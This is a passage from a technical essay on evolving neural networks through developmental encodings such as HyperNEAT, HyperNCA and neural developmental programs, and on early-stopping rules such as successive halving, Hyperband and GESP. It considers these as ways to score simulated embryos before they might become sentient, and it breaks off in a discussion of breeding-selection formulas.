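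HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to wire a nervous system. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) demonstrated it on visual and food-gathering tasks.

1. The experimenter places the neurons on a plane, for example with sensors along one edge and actuators (the outputs that move the body) along the other.
2. For every pair of neurons, the program feeds the sender's and the receiver's coordinates into the CPPN, which returns the weight of the connection: w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).
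3. The program leaves out connections whose weights are close to zero.
4. It tests the finished network, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutates the CPPNs of the best performers, sometimes adding a function or a link.

The two-number rule for XOR is a tiny hand-made version of this. Stanley and his coauthors evolved networks with over eight million connections.

HyperNEAT leaves the experimenter to decide where the neurons between sensors and actuators should go. Risi and Stanley (2012), in *An Enhanced Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving the Placement, Density, and Connectivity*, removed that requirement with a version called ES-HyperNEAT. It puts neurons where the CPPN's output varies a lot, on the theory that a uniform region carries little information. Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *On Scaling Coordinate-Based Neuroevolution*, set out the procedure in detail:

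1. Starting from a sensor, the program divides the plane into four squares and asks the CPPN for the weight of a connection from the sensor to the centre of each.
2. If the four weights differ enough, it divides the squares again, down to a maximum depth.
3. It keeps a point as a neuron only if the weight there differs from the weights on both sides of it, either horizontally or vertically.
4. It repeats the search from the neurons it has just found, then connects neurons to the actuators.
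5. It deletes every neuron that does not lie on a path from a sensor to an actuator.

In one maze experiment, a CPPN with 18 connections produced a network with 256 connections. But according to *Tensor-Accelerated Eager Multi-Resolution Grids for Evolving Large-Scale Substrates* (2026), each extra level of depth in the search roughly quadruples the time, and at depth seven there are 21,845 possible positions. Rules for stopping unpromising ES-HyperNEAT runs reduce the number of networks built, but not the computing needed to build each one. A score that requires the finished wiring can therefore take a lot of computing even if the network is never run.

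A one-pass encoding produces the adult network directly from the genome, with no intermediate stages of growth. If the cut-off allows an adult network that never runs, the program can score its complete wiring. A structural limit rules out building the complete network, but HyperNEAT computes each connection independently, so the program could still score a random sample of connections, say 1 per cent, without assembling a network.

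A one-pass encoding can also have something like stages. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, added the organism's age to the CPPN's inputs, so the same genome yields a different network at each age. The experimenters themselves fixed which neurons existed at each age and where they were. The simulated animals, some loosely based on a young fish, had to turn with a moving pattern or swim towards a light.

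Networks evolved only at the youngest age generally failed at later ages, and those evolved only at the oldest age failed at earlier ones. When selection covered three ages, networks usually performed well at the ages in between too. Early scores can therefore mislead, because a genome that produces a competent juvenile may not produce a competent adult unless selection also covered adults. Successful genomes also differed in how sparse their networks became with age and in whether they relied on the neurons that appeared late.

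The program can compute any of these stages without computing the earlier ones, whereas an embryo has to develop through its stages in order. An experimenter can generate the network at a fifth of its full age and never create an older one.

### Networks that grow

The textbook chapter *Indirect encodings* divides developmental encodings into models of cell growth, rewriting grammars such as L-systems, and combinations of evolution with learning. Much recent work belongs to the first group and builds on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same rule, based only on their neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network.

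In *HyperNCA*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and colleagues (2022) used a neural cellular automaton to grow the connection weights of another network. They filled a three-dimensional grid with random numbers, applied the automaton for a fixed number of steps, and read the resulting numbers as weights. They evolved only the automaton, which had 314 parameters and grew a network of 1,792 weights that made a simulated four-legged robot walk.

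In the team's pictures of one growing network, the weights quickly settled into an overall pattern, and the remaining steps mostly seemed to refine it. If that is typical, a score taken halfway through growth could capture much of the final structure.

In a less encouraging experiment from the same paper, the team evolved an automaton that grew a network for a normal robot in 10 steps, then kept changing it for 20 more steps to suit a robot with damaged legs. On the normal body, the network scored 1,329 after the first 10 steps and only 21 after the next 20. The same rules that produce early competence can therefore later undo it, after a test has measured it. Evolution had selected for this change, so the experiment doesn't show that late growth usually has this effect.

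A neural developmental program grows the network itself, often from a single neuron, whereas HyperNCA grows only the weights of a network of fixed size. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023), every neuron has a copy of the same small program and a list of numbers describing its state. In each cycle, neurons exchange information with their neighbours and update their states. The program then determines which neurons divide, connects each new neuron to its parent and the parent's neighbours, and sets the weights.

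One such program grew a network that balanced a pole on a moving cart, a standard test called CartPole. The network grew from one neuron to two, four, five and then ten, and reached the maximum score of 500. On Lunar Lander, which involves landing a spacecraft, another program's network averaged 116 points over 100 attempts, well below the 200 needed to solve the task.

The table compares the size of the genome with the size of the network it produces.

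| Encoding | Task | Numbers in the genome | Connections in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct list | XOR | 5 | 5 |
| Rule based on position | XOR | 2 | 5 |
| Neural developmental program | XOR | 14 | 7 |
| Neural developmental program | CartPole | 162 | 33 |
| Neural developmental program | Lunar Lander | 868 | 78 |
| HyperNCA | Lunar Lander | 226 | 288 |
| HyperNCA | Four-legged walking | 314 | 1,792 |
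| HyperNCA, deeper network | Four-legged walking | 548 | 22,960 |

Growth rules can therefore take more space than the network they produce. They save space only when the same rules build a large network.

In both systems, the program can finish growing the network before any sensor signal enters it. This is compatible with the previous section's safeguard, in which the program blocks activity until the early score is available. But the neurons of a neural developmental program exchange messages while they grow, much as cells in an embryo exchange chemicals. This is of little concern in networks of ten neurons, but if someone evolved much more complex growth programs, the computation during growth might itself raise concerns about sentience.

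### Whether growing a network makes it better

An experimenter who wants to score embryos would presumably accept a somewhat worse search. So far, grown networks have mostly matched those built in one pass without beating them.

HyperNCA seems to compress better than a one-pass encoding, though a large enough one-pass genome performs better. In the walking task, HyperNCA's 314-parameter genome scored 1,192, while a one-pass encoding scored 1,078 with 704 parameters and over 1,400 with 5,280. On Lunar Lander, the two methods scored 252 and 264, a small difference given how much the results varied between attempts.

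Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, compared neural developmental programs more directly with a one-pass encoding on four tasks with simulated bodies. They found no statistically significant difference, though three training runs per method could be too few to detect a moderate one. They state that their results show no benefit from growing a network over time. On two of the four tasks, a direct encoding reached high speeds much sooner than either of the other methods.

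Their first attempts failed completely. All the neurons soon drifted into the same state and so made the same decisions, and the weights exploded or vanished. The team fixed this by giving each founding neuron a permanent label that its descendants inherit. They also tried having a neuron that had just changed prevent its neighbours from doing the same for two steps. This helped keep the neurons different even without labels.

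Without either remedy, differences between neurons disappeared within the first few of 15 growth steps. A program could measure this loss in a very young embryo, long before there was a network to run. This measurement would be a good example of an early score, although it detects only one kind of failure.

### Growth that continues during life

In the systems described so far, growth ends before the simulated organism begins to act. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a lifelong neural developmental program, in which the network keeps adding and deleting connections while it controls a body, in response to its own activity and to rewards. The network starts with 32 or 64 neurons that are either randomly connected or unconnected.

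Some versions also have a phase resembling development before birth. For 100 steps, the sensors produce random signals with statistics tuned by evolution, and the network wires itself in response. Animal brains do something similar before their senses work. The same growth rules continue to apply once real signals arrive. Networks with this phase could often balance a pole on their first attempt, while those without it usually needed practice.

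The team compared the lifelong program with a version that stopped changing after the first phase. The lifelong version did somewhat better on CartPole and much better on a foraging task where the food kept moving from one end of a track to the other. So an experimenter who wants adaptable organisms may have good reason to prefer the encoding that is hardest to stop early.

It is hard to choose when to stop the simulation because the network is already active while it forms, and blocking all signals would also stop its growth. Stopping before the first random signals would leave only the genome and a random or empty network to score. A later cut-off would allow activity that, in a large enough brain, might already involve feelings.

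The same study contains the most direct evidence that early growth can reveal later failure. Plantec and colleagues grew 1,000 networks from one genome, each from a different random start, and tracked the mean and variance of the weights. Most of the change happened in a short early period. In some of the evolved programs, the networks that later failed had taken an unusual path during that period.

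This is promising because the mean and variance of the weights are trivial to compute. It also shows a limit of scoring genomes, since all 1,000 networks had the same genome and would have received the same score. However, the result held for only some programs, and it concerns differences among copies of one genome, whereas an evolutionary search mainly needs to compare different genomes.

### Checks on a network that never runs

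Candidates that fail to grow are the easiest to reject. In Plantec and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, for example, whole populations soon evolved to produce empty networks. A program can check, without running a network, whether it is empty, has stopped at a single neuron, or has neurons that have all become identical.

The next check is whether any path connects the sensors to the actuators. ES-HyperNEAT already does this when it prunes a new network. It traces connections forwards from the sensors and backwards from the actuators, then keeps only the neurons that both searches reach. If none remain and no sensor connects directly to an actuator, the organism cannot respond to its surroundings, whatever its weights are. The check takes little computation and never rejects a good candidate for a task that requires such a response, but many networks that cannot do the task would also pass.

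Size is a less reliable guide. Najarro and colleagues trained separate neural developmental programs for different lengths of growth. On Lunar Lander, the average score rose from 24 with 13 neurons to 130 with 37, then fell to 110 with 77. A minimum size might therefore be useful, but choosing the largest embryos would not be. A maximum size would also have a moral use, because it would keep the search from growing brains larger than the task needs.

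*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many candidates such checks should remove. The study used MorphoNAS, a system in which simulated chemicals spread across a grid and control when cells divide, become neurons or extend connections. In the study's version, a genome of 54 numbers controls the process, and the same genome always grows the same network. *MorphoNAS* (2025), which describes the system, includes an example network with 31 neurons and 87 connections after 215 steps.

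Medvid and colleagues grew networks from 50,000 random genomes and tested each on CartPole. About 95 per cent were weak, meaning they averaged fewer than 200 of the 500 possible points, and only 769 were close to perfect. The team then let the connections change with experience and searched for the best learning settings for each network separately. The weak networks gained 2 points on average, while one group of fairly good networks gained 61.

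Growth had therefore determined that the weak networks would perform poorly before they were run, at least with this simple form of learning. In principle, checking the networks before running them could have ruled out nearly all the candidates. But the team identified the weak ones by running them, and the study does not show that anyone could have recognised them from their wiring. Using random genomes also makes the task look easier than it is. Later in a search, most candidates are slightly altered copies of successful parents, so fewer fail outright and the experimenter has to choose among networks that all work to some extent. Learning makes that choice harder, because in this study its benefits depended heavily on the individual network.

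### Scores for untrained networks

Engineers who design image-recognition software similarly want to know which of many possible network designs will perform best after training, but training them all takes too long. Some use "zero-cost proxies", which are scores computed before training, while a network's weights are still random. Computing these scores takes about a thousandth of the computing power of even a shortened training run.

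One of the better-known proxies, synflow, makes all the weights positive, feeds in an image whose pixels are all 1, and measures how much each connection contributes to the output. A network with a bottleneck or a break scores badly. In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2021), Mohamed Abdelfattah and colleagues tested synflow on a standard collection of 15,625 designs. The rank correlation between a design's score and its accuracy after training was about 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. A method that briefly trained each network reached 0.61, and a vote combining synflow with two other proxies reached 0.82.

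The proxies are impressively accurate for scores that use no training, though their accuracy varies a lot between tasks and collections of designs. In 2022, Colin White and colleagues found that counting a network's parameters or arithmetic operations often worked about as well, so some of the proxies may measure little more than size.

The figures may not apply to simulated organisms. An image classifier starts with random weights and learns nearly everything in training, so the proxy has to score only the network's layout. In an evolved organism, the genome usually sets the weights too, and success depends on a body and a world that the proxy doesn't measure. A proxy might work best for organisms that are born knowing little and learn most of what they need.

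Most zero-cost proxies also raise a moral problem, because they send at least one batch of data through the network, which means briefly running it. A strict rule against activity would forbid them. Synflow is perhaps the least worrying, since its altered weights and blank input resemble nothing the organism would process in life. Counting connections or tracing paths avoids the problem because neither requires running the network.

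### What computational irreducibility rules out

There is a theoretical argument that early scoring cannot work. A process is computationally irreducible if it follows fixed rules but the only way to find its state after n steps is to compute all n steps. In *HyperNCA*, Najarro and colleagues report the conjecture that brain development is such a process. If so, no formula can predict the adult's exact wiring from a genome, and the experimenter has to let the brain grow.

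Some growth processes can be predicted without running them. The number of cells in the bacterial filament follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, so anyone can calculate the filament's length after 100 steps without growing it. But suppose the conjecture holds for any growth rules that can produce an interesting brain.

Even then, the experimenter would only need to grow the network. With HyperNCA, a neural developmental program or MorphoNAS, the experimenter can complete the growth and store the resulting network without running it. This isn't possible with the lifelong version of the neural developmental program, because its growth and its activity are one process.

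Behaviour may also be irreducible, which is a more serious difficulty. Fehrman and colleagues point out that in a network with feedback loops, small changes in the connections can alter how the whole system behaves, especially once it interacts with a body and a world. They conclude that similar wiring does not guarantee similar behaviour, and that only testing a network can establish what it does. Even with a perfect map of a brain that has never been run, an experimenter might not know exactly what the organism would do.

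However, an early score only has to pick out good candidates more often than chance, and irreducibility does not exclude that. Evolution is evidence that such prediction is possible, because selection works only if the offspring of successful parents tend to do better than average. An experimenter can therefore predict something about a new genome from its parents' results, without growing it.

An early score has to identify the best of a hundred mutated siblings. Family resemblance is not enough for this, because it gives every sibling the same forecast. Experiments are needed to measure how well an early score can separate siblings, and the result probably differs between encodings.

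MorphoNAS would be convenient for testing how well a genome or an early stage of growth predicts adult behavior. An experimenter could grow tens of thousands of its networks, record each one at several stages, and measure how well it balances a pole as an adult. The experimenter could then fit a statistical model to half of the networks and use it to predict the performance of the other half, first from the genome, then from the embryo at steps 50 and 100, and finally from the finished wiring before it is run. Comparing the four correlations between predicted and actual performance would show how much each stage adds. A network that Medvid and colleagues use as an illustration has seven neurons, so few people would object to running thousands like it. The results might overstate how predictable large brains are, because longer growth gives small early differences more time to spread.

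## Rules for stopping an evaluation early

An experimenter who has an early score still needs a rule for which candidates to stop, and when. Engineers have worked on such rules since at least the 1990s, because testing every candidate in full often takes too long. They usually train many versions of a machine-learning program with different settings, such as how fast it learns, and stop the ones that do poorly early on. Other researchers have adapted the idea to evolved robots.

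### Racing

Racing suits candidates whose final score is an average over many tests, such as an organism tried in many random worlds. Maron and Moore (1993) used it in *Hoeffding Races* to choose among statistical models. They wanted to discard bad models quickly and spend most of the computing on telling the better ones apart.

1. The program gives every remaining candidate another test and updates its average score.
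2. It calculates a margin of error for the averages.
3. It drops every candidate whose average plus the margin is lower than the leader's average minus the margin.
4. It repeats these steps until one candidate remains or time runs out.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average of T independent tests has at least a 95 per cent chance of being this close to the true value:

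margin = √(ln 40 / 2T)

After 100 tests the margin is 0.14. If the leader has averaged 0.80, the program can drop a candidate that has averaged 0.50, but one that averages 0.70 stays in the race for about 740 tests. A real race needs somewhat wider margins, because one of its many comparisons could easily go wrong by chance.

Statistical rules for stopping early work only if each test is a fair sample of what the final score measures. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hyperband* that this holds when a program checks a model on part of its test data. It doesn't hold for a half-trained model, which may still change. An embryo may still change too, so an experimenter could measure it very precisely with a thousand tests and still know little about the adult.

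### Successive halving

Successive halving is meant for candidates that change during the evaluation. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the algorithm from earlier work on a simpler problem. The program divides its computing time equally among several rounds. In each round it runs all the remaining candidates for the same time, ranks them and drops the worse half. Half as many candidates then share the same amount of computing, so each gets twice as long in the next round. With 64 candidates and one minute each at the start, the rounds look like this:

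| Round | Candidates | Extra minutes for each | Total minutes for each so far | Minutes of computing in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 | 64 |

The program spends 384 minutes in total, 63 of them on the winner. Testing all 64 candidates for 63 minutes each would take 4,032 minutes, more than ten times as long.

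Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out when the ranking is safe. Suppose that each candidate's score eventually settles at a final value, and let γ(t) be the furthest it can still be from that value after time t. The program is certain to rank two candidates correctly once, for both of them,

γ(t) < ½ × (difference between their final scores)

If one candidate will end at 0.8 and the other at 0.6, each partial score has to be within 0.1 of its final value to guarantee the correct ranking. Candidates whose scores settle slowly or end up close together need longer tests.

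Nobody knows γ(t) in advance. A candidate that has done badly for a long time might still improve, so stopping it always carries some risk of discarding the best one. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, stopping candidates early usually worked well, and halving typically reached about the same accuracy as the standard methods ten times faster.

### Hyperband

Anyone who uses successive halving has to choose how many candidates to start with. On a fixed budget, more candidates means less time for each before the first cut. Starting with many is right only if differences in quality show early, and the experimenter often doesn't know whether they will. Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. Each run, called a bracket, uses roughly the same amount of computing.

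*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) has an example in which a full test takes 81 units of time and each round keeps a third of the candidates. Hyperband's formulas then give five brackets:

| Bracket | Candidates at the start | Time before the first cut | Candidates tested in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 34 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
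| 4 | 8 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | No cut | 5 |

Like a full-life audit, Bracket 5 tests a few random candidates to the end, so it has some chance of finding one whose quality shows late.

Li and colleagues found that Hyperband, which picks settings at random, was 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use earlier results to pick the next settings. Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021) write in *DEHB* that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, but that in long runs it may fall behind methods that learn from earlier candidates. Their method combines Hyperband with an evolutionary algorithm.

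### Bongard's bound

*The Utility of Evolving Simulated Robot Morphology Increases with Task Complexity* (Bongard, 2010) describes a way to stop evaluations early without guessing how the remaining tests would turn out. Bongard evolved simulated robot arms that had to grasp, lift and tell apart up to six objects. The program tested each new robot on one object at a time, and the robot's score for each skill was its average over all the objects. After each object, the program calculated the best score the robot could still reach in each skill by assuming a maximum score on every untried object. If another robot had already equalled or beaten those best possible scores in every skill, the program cancelled the remaining tests.

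For grasping alone, the maximum score was 0.95 per object. Suppose an existing robot has averaged 0.90 over six objects, and a new robot scores 0.70 on its first. The new robot could still average (0.70 + 5 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.91, so the test continues. If it then scores 0.60 on the second object, the best average it can reach is (0.70 + 0.60 + 4 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.85. It can no longer match the existing robot, so the test can stop.

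The program tested each robot on the most recently added object first, because new robots were most likely to fail on it. As a result, the average number of objects each robot was tested on did not rise as the set grew. In *Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (2011), Bongard applied the same principle to several other robot tasks. Each robot's score started high and could only fall during the test. On many of the tasks, this reduced the growth in computing time from polynomial to slower than linear.

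A search with early stopping ends with the same winner as one without it only if no candidate can score above the assumed maximum and the losers leave no offspring. Bongard used preliminary runs to find suitable maximums and then capped the scores there, which took extra computing. Losers must leave no offspring because the program never computes their exact scores, which an algorithm would need if it occasionally let weak candidates reproduce.

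A bound like this would be ideal for embryos because it never rejects the best candidate, but we can rarely prove a limit on the adult's score from its embryo. The check for a path from sensors to actuators is an exception, because failing it limits the adult's score on any task that requires a response.

### GESP and the grace period

Few problems meet Bongard's conditions. Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, proposed a rule called GESP that needs only the candidate's score at each moment of the test. The program stops a candidate θ at time t if

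max{f[t](θ), f[t − g](θ)} < min{f[t](θ*), f[t − g](θ*)}

Here f[t] is the score after time t, θ* is the best candidate that has completed a full test, and g is a grace period. The program doesn't stop any evaluation until the grace period is over.

The formula becomes simpler if scores cannot fall, as with the distance a walking robot has covered. The left side is then the candidate's present score, and the right side is the score the best robot reached g seconds earlier in its own test. Suppose the test lasts 30 seconds and the grace period g is 6 seconds. If the best robot covered 3 metres in its first 6 seconds, the program ends the test of any robot that has covered less than 3 metres by 12 seconds. This includes robots that spin on the spot, which a rule against motionless robots would miss.

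A shorter grace period saves more time but loses more good candidates. Arza and colleagues tried several lengths and recommend 20 per cent of the full test, which did not worsen the results on any task. Stopping early with no grace period gave worse results on average than not stopping early at all. A grace period of 5 per cent worked best on several tasks but very badly on a simulated swimmer.

They tested the rule in five environments, where it saved up to 75 per cent of the computing time:

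| Environment | Task | Effect of GESP |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | Balance a pole on a cart; swing up a pendulum | None for the cart; the pendulum reached a good score in less than half the time |
| Super Mario | Move right through a level of the video game | Similar to a hand-made rule on most of the seven levels; none on a level where Mario usually died early |
| MuJoCo, a physics simulator | Move or balance six different bodies | Significantly faster progress for two of the bodies |
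| Wheeled robot | Visit as many squares of an arena as possible in 30 seconds | 40 to 70 per cent more controllers tested, but no significant gain in score |
| L-System creatures | Evolve a body and a controller that travel far | About 45 minutes of computing instead of three hours |

The cart task shows a limit of GESP. The score is how long the pole has stayed up, so any candidate still in the test has the same score the best one had at that point, and GESP does not stop it.

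The L-System creatures already had a hand-made rule, which stopped any creature that fell behind a fixed pace. This rule was faster than GESP and needed only about 30 minutes. But it changed the goal from travelling as far as possible to travelling as fast as possible, since it stopped slow creatures that would have gone a long way.

Partial scores can also mislead the search by favoring candidates stopped early. In the pendulum task, a controller loses points at every moment, so one that is stopped early loses fewer. Arza and colleagues calculate that a useless controller stopped early could receive less than a third of the penalty of a good one that completed the test. They therefore let only fully tested candidates count as the best. Someone who scores embryos would need a similar precaution and should never rank an embryo's score directly against an adult's.

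GESP, successive halving and Hyperband all rely on the assumption that if one candidate would beat another in the full test, it is probably ahead in the partial test too, especially near the end. When this assumption fails, the rules discard good candidates, and even when it mostly holds, they tend to favour fast learners. It can fail in a maze, for example, if the score is the straight-line distance to the exit, because a robot may have to make its score worse for a while to get out. Arza and colleagues don't expect GESP to work well on such tasks.

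### A threshold for whole evolutionary runs

*Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (Claret, Gygax and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for stopping whole evolutionary runs, not individual organisms. ES-HyperNEAT is a method in which an evolved formula determines where neurons go and how they connect. It has 16 settings, such as population size and mutation rates, and with most combinations evolution makes no progress. The networks had to recognise handwritten digits, a task on which guessing scores 0.1. A full run lasted 17 generations, with 30 to 130 networks in each.

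The team derived the rule from 90 complete runs with random settings. They labelled the top fifth as successful, found the generation by which successful runs had typically begun to learn, and chose the threshold that best separated these runs from the rest. The program records the best score in each generation and stops the run at generation 3 if the median of these scores is at most 0.140. For example, a run with best scores of 0.100, 0.130 and 0.160 has a median of 0.130, so the program stops it even though its latest score is above the threshold.

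To check the rule on new runs, the team let a sample of the stopped runs continue to the end. Of the 180 runs in this check, 83 succeeded. The rule had kept 75 of them, a recall of 0.904, and wrongly stopped the other 8, which the team calls "slow starters". The rule reduced computation by 41.6 per cent, from 3,060 generations to 1,786.

The recall is probably an overestimate. The team chose about equal numbers of stopped and unstopped runs for the check, and ordinary use might produce a very different mix. If the rule stopped four runs in five, and the error rate within each group stayed the same as in the check, it would save about 66 per cent of the computation but lose about 29 per cent of the successful runs.

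The prediction was also unusually easy. At the start, 93 per cent of the runs scored at chance, and 87 per cent of those still at chance in generation 3 stayed there for the rest of the run. Successful runs jumped ahead at generation 1 and then barely changed. The early score predicted the outcome largely because so little happened afterwards, whereas an embryo has most of its development ahead of it.

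Claret and colleagues also compared their rule with Hyperband and with a search that stopped nothing:

| | Threshold rule | Hyperband | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations computed | 10,656 | 29,574 | 40,260 |
| Best final score | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

The threshold rule used 64 per cent less computation than Hyperband, and the top 5 per cent of its runs were slightly better on average (0.206 against 0.195). But its best run was worse than the best run of either other method. Part of that gap may come from the shorter search, since the version without early stopping computed almost four times as many generations. Still, the best result matters more than the average to someone who wants a single excellent organism.

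The rule did much worse on 824 runs from late in an earlier search, which had already concentrated on good settings. Its recall among the top fifth of these runs was only 31.1 per cent, and it would have stopped the best run. A breeding population converges in a similar way, so a threshold that worked well on the first random genomes could fail later. The full-life audit would therefore have to continue throughout the search.

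### Shortening a life or preventing one

Engineers built these methods to save computing time, and most of them stop a finished controller partway through its behaviour. This shortens the simulated organism's life but does not prevent it. The same is true when the candidate still has to learn. *A Self-adaptive Neuroevolution Approach to Constructing Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Shuai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that trains new networks briefly, then fully trains only those whose scores pass a threshold. This saves a lot of training, but each network is complete before training begins. If such networks were sentient, the rejected ones might already have had experiences.

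If the 64 candidates in the halving example were sentient adults, all 64 would come to life with or without the rule. The rule would cut their combined lifetime from 4,032 minutes to 384, and half of them would live for one minute. This could still be worth doing if their lives were bad. For instance, a simulated ant that has fallen on its back would not have to struggle until the end of the test.

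In practice the number would probably rise, because engineers use the time they save to test more candidates. GESP let researchers test more than twice as many pendulum controllers as full-length tests did in the same computing time. The hand-made rule for L-System creatures let researchers test 10 to 100 times as many.

Claret and colleagues' rule prevents some networks from being created. If a run has 100 networks per generation and stops at generation 3, the program never creates the 1,400 networks of the remaining 14 generations, but it has already built and fully tested about 300. The rule would be a useful addition to early evaluation because it can end a hopeless search, but the experimenter can't use it to decide which embryos in a generation to stop.

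### Making a rule act before the cut-off

The signal has to change first, because an embryo has no behaviour to score. *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (Echevarrieta, Arza and Pérez, 2023) distinguishes early stopping, which interrupts the measurement of the original score, from approximation, which replaces that score with one that takes less computing. Scoring an embryo is approximation, even though the program also stops the candidate early. The distance a robot walks in 6 seconds is part of the distance it walks in 30, but the number of connections in an embryo doesn't measure distance at all, so the experimenter has to learn from adults what the embryo's measurements mean.

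Claret and colleagues' procedure would transfer quite well. An experimenter could grow a sample of candidates to maturity, label the best fifth, and search the records of their growth for the stage and threshold that best separate them from the rest. GESP would transfer less well, because it would have to compare each embryo with the embryo of the best adult so far, and a good candidate of a different kind might develop completely differently.

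Echevarrieta and colleagues also choose how rough an approximation can be. They score the same candidates at several levels of accuracy and pick the level that takes the least computing but still ranks them in the same order as the original score. For embryos, this would mean finding the earliest stage of growth at which scoring them still ranks the adults correctly. If that stage comes after the cut-off, the experimenter has to score the embryos earlier and accept a worse ranking.

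The program has to measure time in growth steps instead of generations or seconds of behaviour. Suppose the steps in the halving table are growth steps and the cut-off is at step 10. The program can rank the embryos at steps 1, 3 and 7, which leaves 8 of the 64. It can't hold the next round, at step 15, without growing all eight past the cut-off. An experimenter who wants only two adults has to keep 2 of the 16 remaining embryos at step 7, instead of 8.

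Hyperband's hedging becomes a drawback on this axis because it lets more candidates grow past the cut-off. With a cut-off at 10 of the 81 units, 24 of its 143 candidates would pass it, most of them from the brackets that first drop candidates late or never drop any. Running bracket 1 alone would let 3 of its 81 candidates through. A grace period also has to end before the cut-off, or the stopping rule will never be applied.

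Earlier decisions also tend to be less accurate. When Claret and colleagues moved their decision from generation 3 to generation 2, using a threshold suited to that generation, the rule made nine more errors in the 180 runs. Waiting until generation 4 brought no significant improvement. An engineer can look for the generation after which waiting stops helping, but an experimenter with a cut-off may have to decide earlier.

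Successive halving and Hyperband need to pause candidates and resume them later, which is often impossible with a physical robot and awkward in many simulators. This is easier with a simulated embryo, because a program can save it as data, or grow it again if the same genome always produces the same network.

The last change is to the weight given to each kind of error. A rule can stop a candidate that would have done well, or let through one that turns out badly. For an engineer, the first error may lose the best design, while the second wastes some computing time. Claret and colleagues weighed these errors when comparing two versions of their rule. One kept 90 per cent of successful runs, and 84 per cent of the runs it let through were successful. The other kept 86 per cent, and 97 per cent of the runs it let through were successful, although it also used a looser definition of success.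 They chose the first version because it lost fewer good runs and saved more computation.

Someone who wants to avoid creating minds might well prefer a rule that rejects more good candidates to one that lets more bad ones through. Each bad candidate that gets through might suffer for nothing. If the program rejects a good candidate as an embryo, that candidate has felt nothing, and the program can often find another.

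Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 genomes would produce good adults. A lenient rule lets 200 candidates grow up, including 45 of the good ones. A strict rule lets 40 grow up, including 20 of the good ones. The strict rule loses more than half of the good candidates, but the experimenter can compensate by scoring 2,250 genomes instead of 1,000. That yields the same 45 good adults as the lenient rule, and only 90 organisms grow up instead of 200.

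For the same reason, the program should stop a candidate if the early score leaves its quality in doubt. Bongard's bound instead lets every robot continue until the program has proved it inferior. A fixed threshold has a related weakness, because it doesn't limit how many candidates pass, and nearly all of them might after a few good generations. Successive halving lets a fixed number through, however good the batch is.

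Scoring more genomes does not help if the stopping rule always rejects the same kind of organism. If the best adults all develop slowly as embryos, a strict early cutoff could remove them from every batch, and the experimenter would see only that the search had stopped improving.

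## What selection on an early score does to the adult organism

Selecting on an early score can improve the adults a good deal in one generation, even if the score predicts mature fitness rather poorly. Animal and plant breeders know how much improvement to expect, because they often choose parents on a trait they can measure early to improve one that appears late. Over many generations the prospects are worse, because the population adapts to the score.

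### The gain in one generation

Early score and mature fitness are easiest to measure in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about one candidate in six is more than 1 SD above average, and one in 44 is more than 2 SD above. Calculating the gain then takes three steps.

1. Suppose the predictive correlation is r and the relationship is a straight line. Candidates whose early score is 1 SD above average then have a mature fitness that averages r SD above average. With r = 0.5, embryos that score 2 SD above average become adults that are typically 1 SD above average.
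2. The program keeps the top fraction of the batch. The average early score of these survivors, in SD, is the selection intensity, i.
3. The survivors' average mature fitness therefore exceeds the batch average by this amount, where σ is the standard deviation of mature fitness:

gain = i × r × σ

For a bell curve, i is the height of the curve at the threshold divided by the fraction kept.

| Fraction kept | Selection intensity i | Gain in SD if r = 0.2 | Gain in SD if r = 0.5 |
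|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 1.68 |

Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, while keeping 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent raises it by only about half. *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, a 2019 paper on breeding, concludes that breeders have most to gain by improving the correlation. A species' rate of reproduction limits the intensity of selection, and nobody controls the spread. Reproduction limits intensity much less in a simulation, where a program can generate as many genomes as the experimenter has the computing power to score.

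### What the offspring inherit

The survivors' own fitness is only part of what matters to a search, because some of it is luck that they can't pass on. Breeders allow for this with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The gain among the offspring is

offspring's gain = i × h_E × h_M × r_G × σ

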